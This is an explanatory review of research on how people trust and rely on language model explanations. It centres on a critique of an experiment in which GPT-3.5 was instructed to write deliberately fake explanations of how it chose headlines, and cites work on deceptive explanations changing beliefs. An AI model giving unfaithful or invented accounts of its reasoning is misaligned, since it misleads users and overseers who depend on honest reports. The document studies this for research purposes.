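# Human trust in deceptive and unfaithful language model responses

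## Trust, reliance, faithfulness and how each is measured

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are AI systems that produce text in reply to a written request. People ask them factual questions, have them summarise documents and take their advice on decisions, often on matters they cannot easily check. Researchers who study human trust in these models look at how people decide whether to accept a model's output, and how closely those decisions follow the model's accuracy. They take much of their vocabulary from older work on autopilots and other automation, and some from the psychology of trust between people.

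Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Why Would You Suggest That?* that people who see a model's responses one at a time trust them all about equally, even those with deliberately false explanations. The significance of this finding depends on what "trust" covers and what was false about the explanations.

A response is everything the model shows the user. It often includes both an answer and an explanation, which is text that gives reasons for the answer or describes how the model reached it. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and justifies it. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the text of those steps is called a reasoning trace.

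### Correct, faithful, plausible, deceptive

An answer is correct if it matches the facts, but an explanation's faithfulness depends on the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation is plausible when people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right. A deceptive response is one that an instruction or training has shaped so that the reader forms a false belief.

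A response can easily be accurate but unfaithful. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and adds, "I think it's Canberra." The model would have answered Sydney without the user's guess, but instead it answers Canberra and explains that Parliament has met there since 1927. The answer and the statement about Parliament are both correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the guess that decided the answer.

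If the model answers Sydney because it picked the country's largest city, and says so, the explanation is faithful but the answer is wrong. If it answers Canberra because the user suggested it, and says so, the answer is right and the explanation is faithful, but few readers would accept the reason as a good one. A model instructed to invent a reason might answer Canberra and explain that the first British settlers landed there. The user would then know the capital but have a false belief about how it became the capital.

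In each of these cases, the user sees the name of a city and a sentence supporting it. The user does not know the capital, cannot look inside the model and has not read the instruction, so they can judge the sentence only by how convincing it sounds. By that standard, the faithful explanation, "because you suggested it", does worst. A reader with some background can catch some faults, such as the false claim about the settlers, but the explanation about Parliament is unfaithful and would still pass any fact-check. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. People who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead.

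Researchers test faithfulness on the model instead. In an erasure test, they delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the answer changes. The same logic shows that the first Canberra answer is unfaithful, because the model answers Sydney when the user's guess is removed. Such tests are better at refuting faithfulness than at establishing it, since one counterexample refutes it, while proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that every explanation simplifies and so must depart from the model's process somewhere, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Part of Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, examines whether the existing faithfulness metrics for reasoning traces are reliable.

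Sun also lists utility, which means that an explanation helps people reach their goal. An explanation's utility is not evidence that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the correct outputs and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

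### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on how people use machines. Lee and See define trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent, human or machine, will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. In a widely cited 1995 article on trust between people, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had instead defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. They also named three perceived grounds for trusting someone: ability, the skill to do the task; integrity, adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable; and benevolence, the extent to which the other party's motives agree with one's own.

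Lee and See adapt these grounds to machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Users can learn about performance from a record of right and wrong answers. An explanation seems to show them the process, but an unfaithful one misrepresents it. Sharma and colleagues observe that much work on "trustworthy" language models looks only for bias and malicious intent. These relate to benevolence but not to the other grounds.

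People can trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See define calibration as the match between trust and actual capability, and resolution as how finely trust separates more capable from less capable performance. Someone who correctly believes that a model is right 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust overall. But if they trust every answer equally, their trust has no resolution and does not help them find the wrong 20%.

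Reliance means acting on the model's answer. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the model's accuracy.

Trust affects reliance, but Lee and See list other influences, including workload, time pressure, the effort of using the automation and operators' confidence in their own skill. A student who doubts a model may still use its answer an hour before a deadline, and a lawyer who trusts it may still look up every citation because the court will check them. Reliance can also be passive. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide for experimenters, contrasts it with delegation, in which a person deliberately hands over a task.

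People's trust ratings often don't match how much they rely on a system. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust in automation with their dependence on it, and found that the average correlation was quite low. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and several that found large gaps. In one of the latter, people answered comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot, and the researchers called the gap the "trust reliance paradox". The gap was particularly clear in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, where one group worked with automation that became more reliable during the experiment and another with automation that became less reliable. In both groups, people's use of the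 advice followed its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change. An earlier experiment had found that ratings did change. The main difference was that participants in the later experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have changed how they perceived it.

For language models, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared trust and reliance directly in *Show Me the Evidence*. Their 208 participants read eight factual claims, each with an AI verdict, and chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. Afterwards they rated their trust in the system. The correlation between trust and following the verdicts was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. This result needs caution because the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of its three groups. The groups did not differ in trust or in how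 often they followed the AI, so three negative correlations could hardly combine into a positive one, and the paper probably contains a sign error.

In the 2024 experiment, participants imagined that they were reporters choosing a headline and rated their agreement with the sentence "I trust this assistant" on a five-point scale. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this setup lacked the uncertainty in Lee and See's definition of trust and that they had no objective measure of it. The ratings record attitudes toward an assistant in an imagined situation and do not directly measure how many bad headlines a reporter would print.

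### Counting acceptances

Measuring reliance requires answers whose correctness the researcher knows. Take an invented case: a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts 72 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. User B also accepts 72 of the right answers, but only 4 of the wrong ones. Two acceptance rates describe each person:

- H = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers
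- F = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

H is 0.90 for both users. F is 0.80 for user A and 0.20 for user B.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a different ratio, the false trust rate. It starts from the answers that a person accepted and gives the share of them that were wrong:

- false trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

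User A accepted 88 answers, 16 of them wrong, for a false trust rate of 18%. User B accepted 76, of which 4 were wrong, which makes 5%. The measure is easy to grasp, and it answers a practical question: how many of the things I now believe are false? But it mixes the person's behaviour with the model's error rate. If e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, the false trust rate equals eF ÷ (eF + (1 − e)H). Keep both users exactly as they are and change only the model:

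| | Model wrong on 5% of questions | Wrong on 20% | Wrong on 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (H = 0.90, F = 0.80) | 4% | 18% | 47% |
| User B (H = 0.90, F = 0.20) | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The careless user with the best model has a lower false trust rate than the careful user with the middling one, so false trust rates can't be compared between studies with different error rates. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong because, with a nearly perfect model, false trust is rare even among people who accept everything. Their participants' false trust rates ranged from 41% to 47%, compared with the 50% that accepting answers at random would have produced. The rate also excludes right answers that people reject, so someone who accepts one right answer and rejects the other 99 has a false trust rate of zero.

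Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, offers a way to separate the person from the model. It assumes that each answer gives the reader some sense of how right it seems. Right answers seem somewhat more right on average, the two groups overlap, and the reader accepts whatever lies above a personal threshold. Two numbers follow:

- discrimination: d' = z(H) − z(F)
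- acceptance bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve that peaks at zero and is measured in standard deviations. The point z(p) has a share p of the curve's area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 99% counts more than four times as much as a rise from 50% to 59%. Discrimination d' is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer as the reader perceives them, and it is zero for a reader who cannot tell them apart. A negative c means the reader has a low threshold and generally leans toward accepting answers.

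For user A, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.80) is 0.84, so d' is 0.44 and c is −1.06. User B's z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d' of about 2.1 and a c of −0.22. Telling user A to be more sceptical of this model would be bad advice. User A already rejects 4 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so accepting all 100 would have led to fewer mistakes. A leaning toward acceptance is reasonable when the model is usually right. User A needs better discrimination between right and wrong answers, and a warning that lowers both H and F does not necessarily improve it.

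The formulas can be applied to data from the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues. Participants used the AI's verdict on 73% of the claims where it was correct and 36% of those where it was incorrect. That gives a d' of roughly 1.0, a c close to zero and, since half the verdicts were wrong, a false trust rate of 33%. The d' is approximate because it comes from group averages and because choosing to do more research is not the same as rejecting a verdict. The model behind d' also assumes bell curves of equal width, and researchers have to adjust rates of exactly 0 or 1 slightly because they have no finite z.

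None of these counts distinguishes being influenced by a model from agreeing with it. A user who already knew the answer and sees it confirmed adds to H just as much as one who changed their mind. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, deal with this by having people decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the advice. They reserve the term appropriate reliance for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, and they measure it with two ratios:

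- relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A person who starts out wrong on 20 questions where the model is right, and switches to the model's answer on 15 of them, has a relative AI reliance of 75%. The measure excludes every case where the person and the model initially agree, including those where both are wrong. It also requires people to answer before seeing the model's response, which people rarely do when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

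There is no settled standard for measuring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Ten counted overreliance and underreliance directly, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two examined whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed the decision. The most common measure, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of people's final decisions, which cannot show whether they told good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation. This avoids blaming people for errors that neither source of information could have revealed.

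Open-ended work is harder to score, because there may be no single answer to accept or reject. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible errors in a model's output while 77 people used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan, then checked to what extent the errors appeared in the finished work. They also logged clicks, scrolling and pasting, because the finished work alone could not show how an error got there. A participant may have doubted the passage but decided that the model was probably right, or may have pasted it in without reading it.

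## The 2024 headline experiment and its claim of equal trust

Sharma and colleagues work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre. They presented their experiment as a poster at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. Their claim of equal trust (the abstract's word is "equitably") rests on one online survey about news headlines.

### Eleven responses to each article

Ninety-nine people completed the survey, playing reporters who had to choose a headline. They first matched headlines to topics in a short game that checked whether they were paying attention. Each participant then read an article snippet, usually a sentence or two long. In one snippet, a divorced woman recalls drunk texting and a little stalking, and assures readers in the same position that they will survive. The snippets came from LaMP, a public set of tasks for testing how well models adapt to individual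 users. Sharma and colleagues drew 16 at random and replaced those on topics, such as politics, that might affect trust for unrelated reasons.

Participants saw eleven responses to their snippet, one at a time and in random order. For each one, they used the same five-point scale to rate their trust in "this assistant" and how far they agreed that the response made sense and that it helped them decide on a headline. They then ranked some of the responses by trustworthiness within three groups. They repeated all of this with a second snippet, for a total of 66 ratings and six rankings per person. The survey took about 30 minutes instead of the planned 15, and participants received a $5 gift card.

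The researchers generated the headlines with GPT-3.5 because more people had used it than GPT-4, which was behind a paywall. They prompted it for several styles of response, and for most styles they used two versions of the prompt. One gave the model only the snippet, and the other added five earlier articles by the same journalist, with their headlines.

| Response | Snippet only | With earlier articles |
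|---|---|---|
| Headline alone | Yes | Main text only |
| Headline after a stock sentence claiming deep thought | Yes | No |
| Explanation, then headline | Yes | Yes |
| Headline, then explanation | Yes | Yes |
| Guesses at the journalist's headlines on other subjects, then headline | Yes | Yes |
| Headline, then false explanation | Yes | Yes |
| The journalist's own published headline | Appendix only | No |

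The paper's main text and appendix agree on ten of the eleven responses but differ on the last. In the main text, it is a plain headline that the model wrote after seeing the earlier articles. According to the appendix, the researchers dropped that headline because it would look too much like the other plain one. They replaced it with the journalist's published headline, to allow for people who distrust anything written by AI, and told participants that a response might come from a model or a human. The appendix is probably accurate, since it explains each choice and its count comes to eleven. If so, one of the "assistants" that participants rated was the journalist who wrote the published headline.

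### The instruction to lie

For the false explanations, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write a headline and then "a completely fake explanation for how you chose to generate the headline", which had to differ from the logic the model had really followed. In the version with earlier articles, they replaced the journalist's most similar articles with randomly chosen ones. The prompt called these a fake history of unrelated articles, and the model had to refer to them directly in its explanation.

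Nobody knew why GPT-3.5 had chosen any of its headlines. To follow the instruction to lie, a model must be able to identify its real reasons and describe different ones. Otherwise, it could give a false explanation when asked for an ordinary one, and might give the true one when asked to lie. In the version with random articles, those articles were in the same prompt as the request for a headline, so they may actually have influenced the headline.

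Sharma and colleagues assumed that the model's ordinary explanations reflected its reasoning, and they call this assumption a key limitation. In the appendix, they cite some evidence that such explanations agree with established methods for finding which parts of an input mattered. They also cite an argument that nobody can truly measure faithfulness in a model whose workings are not interpretable. They did not run an erasure test of their own. The experiment therefore compares explanations written with and without an instruction to lie, and the ordinary ones may have been unfaithful too.

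### Similar ratings, different rankings

Most participants somewhat or strongly agreed with all three statements, whichever response they saw. The average rating was close to 4 out of 5. The researchers tested for differences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of response type while allowing for factors such as age, education and familiarity with language models. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if response type had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Here p was 0.86 for whether the response made sense, 0.92 for usefulness and 0.60 for trust.

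The rankings looked quite different:

| Responses ranked together | Largest p among the pairs that differed | Pairs with no significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet only: claim of deep thought, explanation first, explanation after, false explanation | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | Explanation first and explanation after (p = 0.53) |
| With earlier articles: explanation first, explanation after, false explanation | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | None |
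| Explanation first and guesses about other subjects, each with and without earlier articles | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | The two styles with earlier articles (p = 0.083) and without them (p = 0.062) |

False explanations ranked below ordinary ones both with and without the earlier articles. They still ranked above the headline that came with only a claim of deep thought. From this, Sharma and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation increases trust. But no ranking group included the plain headline, so the only alternative to an explanation was a stock sentence about "thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities". In comments at the end of the survey, participants gave that sentence as a reason for distrust. They also disagreed about explanations in general, and some trusted a response more because it had none.

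According to the discussion section, explanations placed after the headline outranked all others in both versions, but the p-value of 0.53 for the snippet-only version doesn't support this.

### What would show equal trust

A p-value of 0.60 means that the ratings gave no good evidence of a difference in trust, but it doesn't show that trust was equal. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a high p-value can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because there is one and the sample is too small or too noisy to reveal it. Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this on a non-significant result.

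An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, although no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. Researchers first decide on the smallest difference they would care about. Lakens uses the example of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They then test the assumption that the true difference is at least 0.3 points in one direction, and separately the assumption that it is at least 0.3 points in the other. If the data contradict both assumptions, they can treat the two conditions as equivalent for practical purposes.

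When the same people rate both responses, the test uses the difference between each person's two ratings:

- t_lower = (M₁ − M₂ + 0.3) ÷ (SD_diff ÷ √N)
- t_upper = (M₁ − M₂ − 0.3) ÷ (SD_diff ÷ √N)
- SD_diff = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the average ratings, SD₁ and SD₂ their standard deviations, N the number of people and r the correlation between the two sets of ratings. A generous rater tends to give both responses high marks, so r is usually positive, which makes SD_diff smaller and the test more precise. Equivalence requires t_lower to be high enough and t_upper low enough to be significant. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.3 and +0.3.

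Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary explanations average 3.95 and false ones 3.85, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that r is 0.5, so SD_diff is also 1. With 99 people, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to 0.27, and the two count as equivalent. With 25 people, it runs from −0.24 to 0.44, and the result is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference in either case.

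The headline experiment was about the right size for an equivalence test. By Lakens's formula, 96 people who rate both responses give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.3 SD_diff if the true difference is zero. Sharma and colleagues didn't run an equivalence test, and they report no confidence interval for the difference between false and ordinary explanations. They also didn't compare those ratings directly, because they made pairwise comparisons only where the regression had found a significant effect, and it found none for response type. The p-value of 0.60 comes from a test of all the response types at once, which can miss a difference that affects only the two false explanations.

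A claim of equal trust also requires a margin that sets how small a difference must be to count as equal. Tomek and colleagues recommend justifying the margin by its consequences, for instance by asking what result would change clinical practice. The equivalent here would be a drop in trust large enough to make a reporter reject a headline. The survey can't provide that figure because participants never had to use or reject a headline.

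### Rating responses in a row

The claim about isolation has another problem. Participants rated eleven responses to the same snippet in a row, so from the second response on, they could compare each one with those they remembered. By the second round, they had also ranked false explanations directly against ordinary ones. This should have made the false explanations easier to notice, so the lack of any clear effect on the ratings is more striking than it would be under true isolation. However, participants gave 66 very similar ratings in a survey that ran well past its planned length, and some may have grown tired and kept clicking "somewhat agree".

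Analysing only the first response each person saw would remove both influences, but with 99 people and eleven responses, that leaves nine people per response. Lakens calculates that an equivalence test comparing separate groups, with a margin of 0.3 standard deviations, needs 191 people in each group. Park and colleagues later ran an experiment in which each person saw only one response, and trust was lower for faulty responses.

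The wording of the trust question may also have made the ratings more similar. Participants who took "this assistant" to be one system throughout had good reason to give it similar scores each time, while those who imagined a new assistant for every response had only one headline to judge each assistant by. The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other two questions were about the response itself and their ratings varied even less.

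People may have been rating mostly the headlines. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed reasoning in model output, found that users' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the output, even when the reasoning was flawed. In the headline experiment, the instruction to lie seems to have done little harm to the headlines. Sharma and colleagues scored GPT-3.5's headlines by how many words they shared with the journalist's original. With only the snippet, the score was 0.127 for headlines with a false explanation and 0.128 for those that followed an explanation. With earlier articles, both scored 0.138. Word overlap is a crude measure, as the researchers acknowledge, because an article can have many good headlines. But if the headlines were about equally good, a reporter could reasonably trust them equally and would be mistaken only in believing the false explanation of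 how the model arrived at them.

### What the rankings add

Participants had to rank the responses even if they saw hardly any difference between them, so the rankings don't show how strong their preferences were. Someone who rated both responses 4 but found one slightly better would produce the same ranking as someone who found the other outrageous. Forced ranking doesn't explain why false explanations ranked lower, however, because people with no preference would have ordered the responses at random, and the average ranks would have been about equal. The similar ratings and different rankings may therefore both reflect a small preference that most people shared but that a five-point scale is too coarse to register. Psychologists' broader theory of such reversals is called joint and separate evaluation.

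The published p-values for the rankings are also too small. Sharma and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which assumes that the two sets of ranks are independent, but the ranks depend on each other because only one response in each list can be first. Each person also ranked every group twice, and two rankings from one person carry less information than rankings from two people. One of the rating results seems to have the same problem. People who saw AI-generated content "occasionally" and those who saw it "very regularly" differed in trust by an eighth of a standard deviation, with p = 0.0009. Between two groups drawn from 99 people, a difference that small would be far from significant unless the test had treated each rating as coming from a different person.

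The test on the rankings can be roughly corrected. In a list of three responses, the dependence between ranks inflates the test statistic by about 22%. In the worst case, where everyone gave the same ranking in both rounds, the total inflation is about 73%. Correcting for this worst case raises the p-value from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.002. So people did tend to rank the false explanations lower, but the evidence is weaker than the printed figures suggest.

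The p-value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ can be used to estimate how strong the preference was. If the test included both rounds, each style had 198 ranks, and a randomly chosen rank for an ordinary explanation would beat a randomly chosen rank for a false one at least about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. This is a minimum because the p-value is for the weakest significant difference in the group. Many people could still have preferred the false explanation when they saw both.

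### Noticing a lie or disliking a response

Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may identify misleading replies when they can compare them. But participants could have ranked these replies low without identifying a lie. In the version with earlier articles, the false explanations had to discuss articles unrelated to the snippet, so a participant could have marked them down as irrelevant. In the version with only the snippet, the instruction to be "completely fake" may have produced reasons that were merely odd. A hypothetical example is a model claiming that it chose its headline because the letter S brings good luck.

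Participants' comments fit this reading. They said they distrusted responses with irrelevant information, metaphors, restatements of the task, made-up headlines on other subjects or missing explanations. They liked concise answers, informal language and relevant explanations. The paper's summary of these comments includes nothing about spotting a lie. Participants also had little chance to check for one, since the earlier articles were those of the journalist who had written the original story, not their own.

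Irrelevant material doesn't always reduce trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, found that adding citations increased people's trust even when the citations were random, though trust fell when people checked them. Readers may not notice that a citation is irrelevant until they check it, but they can see that an explanation discusses unrelated articles as they read it. This may be why the false explanations ranked poorly. A better test of lie detection would use false explanations as relevant and well written as the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model given the same instruction would probably invent more convincing reasons.

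### The claim that survives, and its later use

When people in the experiment rated a series of GPT-3.5's headline suggestions, their trust ratings didn't detectably depend on the type of explanation. But when they ranked the same suggestions, they tended to put those with deliberately false explanations below those with ordinary ones. It is still unknown whether the ratings were equal within any useful margin, or what people would have done with a false explanation outside a survey.

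Sharma and colleagues were planning further studies with a more objective measure of trust and a task that, unlike the headline task, was personal to the participants. Participants in the headline survey also had nothing to lose by trusting a bad response, whereas Palod and colleagues paid a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgement to give people a reason to look closely.

Self-reports and behaviour can move in opposite directions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time. For half of the participants, each prediction came with an explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI's suggestions, and they were more critical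 of its performance, yet they reported more trust in it. The trust result is uncertain because only 31 people completed that questionnaire. The groups also differed by chance, with the group given explanations guessing 70% of the songs correctly on their own, compared with 63% in the other group. Even so, it would be risky to infer from similar trust ratings that people would rely on honest and deceptive responses to a similar degree.

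Later authors have sometimes repeated the headline finding without its limits. In their review of earlier work, Palod and colleagues write that users who rated responses in isolation found those with unfaithful explanations "as equally trustworthy as those with genuine explanations". But a non-significant difference in ratings does not show that trust was equal, and the model's ordinary explanations had not been verified as genuine. The original abstract's wording encourages readers to conclude that trust was equal.

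Other experiments on deceptive explanations used different tasks and measures, and not all of them found that deceptive and honest explanations had equal effects. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured people's beliefs about misinformation rather than their trust in an assistant, and found that deceptive explanations changed those beliefs more often than honest ones did.

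## Why people notice differences side by side that they miss one at a time

Participants in the main experiment gave false and ordinary explanations similar trust ratings but ranked the false ones lower. Psychologists have studied this kind of mismatch for decades, mostly with consumer goods. They call comparing items side by side "joint evaluation" and judging them one at a time "separate evaluation".

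### The evaluability hypothesis

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted to buy a second-hand music dictionary for $10 to $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, undamaged dictionary offered more. This second difference was not significant (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between the two conditions was (p < 0.001).

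Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Students know that more entries are better, but few know whether 10,000 is a lot for a music dictionary. When they see only one dictionary, the number of entries therefore has little effect on the price they offer. They can judge the cover without a comparison, so its condition largely determines the price. Students who see both dictionaries learn that one has twice as many entries as the other, but they learn little new about the covers. They then give the entries more weight relative to the cover, and if the shift is large enough, their preference reverses.

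A larger set of experiments showed that ratings depend strongly on a reference point. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, had 294 students each rate one university applicant from 0 to 10. The applicant had taken an exam the students had never heard of.

| What students knew about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
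|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher scores are better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who had no reference point rated all the scores nearly the same, and none of the differences was significant. Those who knew the average distinguished high scores from low ones but differentiated little among the high scores or among the low ones. Only those who knew the range gave each score a clearly different rating.

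Knowing the usual range of a feature can remove a preference reversal. In one experiment, 202 students said what they would pay for CD changers, machines that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students knew that less distortion is better, but only some learned that distortion ranges from 0.002% to 0.012% on most machines.

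| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, seen together | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, seen together | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, seen alone | $222 | $177 |

Students who had read one sentence about the range of distortion on the market preferred the machine with less distortion, whether or not they saw the other one. The sentence let them judge distortion without a second machine for comparison.

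### What a second response can reveal

Readers can easily judge the fluency of a single response because they have read a lot of other prose to compare it with. They have much more difficulty judging whether an explanation matches what led the model to its answer. If readers rely on fluency when they see one response at a time, and the false explanations were about as fluent as the ordinary ones, the evaluability hypothesis predicts similar trust ratings for both.

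The headline experiment did not test this interpretation. Sharma and colleagues neither measured how easily participants could judge each quality of a response nor varied what participants knew about explanations. Hsee did measure ease of judgement in a study about hiring a programmer. Students rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant on a scale from 1 to 4. They scored 3.7 for a grade average, but only 2.1 for the number of programs a candidate had written in an unfamiliar language. For model responses, researchers could show people examples of very good and very bad explanations before asking them to rate single ones. If their ratings then distinguished false explanations from ordinary ones, the result would support the evaluability hypothesis.

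The dictionary analogy is limited because the students could read the number of entries and lacked only a sense of how good it was. A model's response doesn't come with a faithfulness score, so a second response gives the reader a reference point only if it differs in faithfulness and the reader can see the difference. In the Canberra example, a reader who saw both explanations would probably still prefer the unfaithful one about Parliament to the admission that the user had suggested the answer.

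People who see only one option still compare it with others of its kind. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which students imagined receiving a graduation gift. Some imagined a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others imagined a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The scarf group thought the giver was more generous, because students judged the scarf against other scarves and the coat against other coats. Someone reading a single explanation may likewise compare it with other chatbot explanations they remember, so a false one in the usual style would seem normal.

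People can also give visible flaws too much weight when they judge options one at a time. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with 31 intact dishes and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. Readers might likewise trust an explanation less because it admits a doubt, even if it contains everything in a shorter, more confident one.

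### A small preference that only ranking brings out

A simpler explanation is that people see the same slight difference in both situations, but a five-point scale is too coarse to record it. Sharma and colleagues lean toward this view in their discussion, suggesting that people don't express a difference in trust unless they have to give a ranking, and that they may not be aware of their preference.

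A coarse scale can't explain the CD changer result, because it can hide a small preference but can't reverse it, and students in every condition answered in dollars. In the headline result, by contrast, the preference disappeared in the ratings but did not reverse, and participants switched from rating to ranking at the same time as they switched from single responses to groups. Hsee and colleagues warn that these two changes often occur together outside the laboratory. They also count options that one person sees in a row, like the headline responses, as only partly separate.

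The way people answer can change their preferences even when they see the options together. Hsee and colleagues cite experiments by Nowlis and Simonson in which everyone saw the same products side by side. People who had to choose one tended to prefer cheaper products, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product preferred more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

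For model responses, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement from human annotators. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. Annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, said which response in a pair was better or whether the two were equal. The researchers then compared the two sets of judgements on 500 pairs:

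| | Equal in direct comparison | First response better | Second response better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First response rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second response rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Rating responses separately and comparing them directly gave the same result for only about 41% of pairs. In most disagreements, one method produced a tie, while the two methods favored opposite responses in 14% of all pairs. When two responses had equal ratings, annotators who compared them directly still picked a winner about two-thirds of the time, even though they could call them equal. Pairs on which the methods disagreed were also closer in perceived quality. Both findings fit the idea that direct comparison brings out small preferences.

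Some of the disagreement was noise. When a fourth annotator compared the same pairs as three others, their choice matched the majority's only 63% of the time, even with half credit when only the annotator or only the majority chose "equal". The annotators' comments suggest that they may also have weighed qualities differently when comparing responses than when rating them separately. In one example, those comparing responses preferred a dense one and found the other dull, while those rating them separately marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with density favored in separate ratings and accuracy in comparisons, so it is unclear which qualities matter more when people compare responses.

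Language models that act as judges show some of the same patterns. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), model judges often scored the better response in a pair above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly lower. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that models comparing school texts and student essays made inconsistent choices mainly when the two texts were close in quality.

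Single ratings can be more informative than this. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores for a set of texts and scores calculated from people's pairwise choices. Experts may already have their own reference points, as the students did once they knew the range of exam scores.

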